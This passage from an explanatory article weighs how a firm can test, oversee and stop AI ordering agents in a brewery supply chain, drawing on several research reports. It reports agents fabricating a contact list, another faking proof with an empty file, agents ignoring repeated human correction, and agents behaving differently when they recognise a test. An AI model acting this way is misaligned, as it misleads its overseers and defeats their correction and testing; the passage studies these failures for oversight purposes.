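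A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Dai and colleagues advise setting thresholds by weighing missed problems, false alarms, detection delays and reviewers' workload together. If each of the forty agents placed one order an hour, they would place 960 a day. If the software flagged 5% of these and each took ten minutes to check, the 48 flagged orders would fill one reviewer's eight-hour day. In a crisis, the software would flag more orders, so the queue would grow and the response would slow.

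Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the workload exceeds the cap. They also suggest inserting known errors into the review queue to measure what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the firm should expect at least one in five bad orders to get through.

An order to stop, or a change to an agent's limits, also has to reach the agent. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a manager lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Software should check the limit again just before each purchase. Similarly, stopping a lead agent isn't enough if the agents it started keep running.

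Telling agents that they are wrong doesn't reliably stop them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chats and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

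Some feedback loops move too fast for a human to override them in time. In the retry-storm example, an engineer who arrived after ten minutes could still empty the queue but couldn't prevent the overload, so automatic limits would have to take effect before then.

### Is simulation good enough?

The case for relying on simulation is largely practical. A firm can't wait for its suppliers to fail in every possible way, and it shouldn't cause a real shortage to see how its agents react. Supply chains also change over hours to weeks, so Dai and colleagues suggest running stress tests continuously on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real chain. If a test reveals a problem, the firm could then intervene before it occurs in the real chain.

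Reid and colleagues are more sceptical about current testing. They see a wide gap between simplified simulations and real use, where agents adapt to one another and the links between them change. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. To check for this, they suggest telling the agent in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is in real use, with everything else the same.

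Dai and colleagues also warn that a digital twin built around ordinary conditions can reinforce a focus on average performance. They treat simulated results as evidence for a decision, not as permission to act. Their example of a rare fault that reached the public is a software problem that could have caused Waymo's driverless taxis to pass stopped school buses. A US regulator disclosed the resulting recall in December 2025.

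Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. When harm spreads quickly, the damage from waiting can be many times greater than the burden of acting early, while the burden of precautions often grows only in proportion to their extent. By the same reasoning, a firm has good reason to withhold authority from a system that fails in simulation, even if nobody has seen the failure in real life. Success in simulation is a weaker reason to grant authority, because the simulator may have left something out.

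Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that precaution means giving up too many benefits. Suppose the agents save $500 per beer each season, so postponing the release of ten beers by a season costs $5,000. If the extra testing lowers the chance of a $50,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of only $450. Based on expected costs alone, the group should release the agents now, but waiting makes sense if a $50,000 loss would ruin the group.

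Simulation is good enough to justify a limited trial at the brewery, because the cap limits the harm from a mistake in the simulator, but not to justify removing the cap.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

The brewing group can test and stop every agent because it owns the whole chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid et al., August 2026) sorts systems into three tiers by the rules their agents share. The Australian government's industry department funded and published the report, but the report doesn't set government policy.

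| Tier | Common rules | What a firm can test | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation's own rules | The whole system | Every agent |
| Federated governance | A shared agreement or a platform's terms | Its own agents, or the whole system together with its partners | Its own agents |
| Open environments | None, apart from voluntary standards | Its own agents against simulated strangers | Its own agents |

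If the group sold its wholesaler, the chain would move from singular to federated governance. To test the whole chain, the group would need the new owner to agree to joint tests. Otherwise, it would have to build a stand-in for the wholesaler's agent, and the test would be only as realistic as the group's guesses about that agent.

Mistakes also become harder to reverse. A manager can cancel a wrong order within the group, but an outside wholesaler may already have shipped the beer or ordered more from its own supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before transactions become final. Waiting a day adds little to a three-week delivery, but waiting a week would noticeably increase the swings in orders.

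The firms must also agree on what their data mean, since a field labelled "deadline" could be the shipping date for one and the arrival date for the other. To investigate a failure, they need records that they can combine and that neither can secretly change.

A firm can misjudge which tier it is in. If a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the buyer's system gains an agent the buyer doesn't control, and the buyer may not be told. In open environments, where a firm may know nothing about the other side, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. One safe option is to give the firm's own agent a narrow task and very few permitted actions.

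Organizations have little experience to guide such decisions. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Most used agents whose output people or programs could check, or agents with narrow tasks and strict limits.

### Official requirements

Reid and colleagues call for new standards and methods to evaluate multi-agent systems, which suggests that no adequate official test for them existed in August 2026. For single agents, they refer readers to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). They also list *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners.

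They also cite the Singapore framework for some controls on links between agents, such as tagging data with its origin and mapping which data crosses organisational boundaries. It is unclear from these references whether either document requires tests of interacting agents, or how thorough such tests must be.

It is also unclear what the EU AI Act requires. According to Kolt and colleagues, the Act requires companies to keep detailed records of certain high-risk systems and includes mechanisms for monitoring them and reporting incidents. They criticise its definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", because cascades are hard to foresee. They don't mention a duty to test agents together, but their account is brief and dates from early 2025, so such a duty may still exist. A firm needs to check the current text and whether its ordering agents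 count as high-risk.

Record-keeping is easier to require than testing. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of the full chain of agents' actions. These logs help investigators after a failure, but they don't show how likely a failure is.

### What reopens the assessment

An approval covers only the system the firm tested, and a small change can make that system unstable. Suppose agents act on information that is two rounds old and correct half of the gap they see in each round. Swings die out because the agents correct less than 62% of the gap, which is the limit for stability at that delay. If a model update leads them to correct 65%, swings grow, even if the new model scores better on single decisions. If a new partner adds one round of delay instead, the limit falls to 45%, and swings grow even though the agents still correct only half of the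 gap.

Conditions can also change without any decision by the firm. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that books reservations and passes its tests in a market with a few similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same reservations and have adapted their strategies, so the test results no longer apply.

The firm doesn't have to repeat everything after each change:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
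|---|---|---|
| Model update or new prompt | The cap and the measured delivery times | Agents' gains, simulation and the trial alongside people |
| New partner | The cap on the firm's own orders and its own agents' gains | Delays, simulation, joint tests and the power to stop or cancel |
| Longer delivery times | Agents' gains, if their behaviour hasn't changed | Simulation, the size of the cap and the timing of overrides |

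To notice gradual changes, the firm can give its agents the same situations every week and compare their orders with earlier ones. This follows Reid and colleagues' advice to measure drift against an internal baseline, which stays the same even when the market moves.

The brewery's assessment takes about a year and a half, with 26 weeks alongside people and 50 weeks of limited authority. The supplier may well replace the model in that time. The group can keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, or rely mainly on safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as the cap. If the group raised the cap because one model had performed well, it would have to lower it again when it switched to another.
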